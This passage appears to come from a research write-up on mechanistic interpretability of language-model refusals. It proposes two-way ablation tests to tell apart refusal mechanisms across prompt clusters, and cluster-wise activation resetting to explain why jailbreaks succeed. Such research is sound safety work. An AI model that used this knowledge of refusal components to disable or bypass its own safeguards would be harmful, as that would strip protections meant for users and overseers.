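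The strongest evidence that two clusters refuse through different mechanisms would be that ablating the components specific to cluster A stops refusals in A but not in B, and ablating those specific to B does the reverse. Seeing only one of these effects isn't enough, because ablating a shared component can also stop refusals in just one cluster. Suppose the model refuses when a signal is above 2, and the signal is 4 for prompts in A and 8 for prompts in B. Ablating a shared component that contributes 3 to both lowers the signals to 1 and 5, so refusals stop only in A even though both clusters depend on that component equally.

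Khindkar and Povarova found something close to this two-way pattern when they ablated harmful-content and self-reference features, but they defined the two groups of prompts themselves and had few prompts in each. A clustering study would also have to intervene at several depths, because ablating a late stage that most refusals share would affect every cluster.

The corresponding test for jailbreaks is to reset components to the values they have on the plain request, one cluster at a time instead of one jailbreak family at a time. Each cluster should include failed attempts that use the same template, because components that change just as much in failed attempts are unlikely to explain the successful ones.
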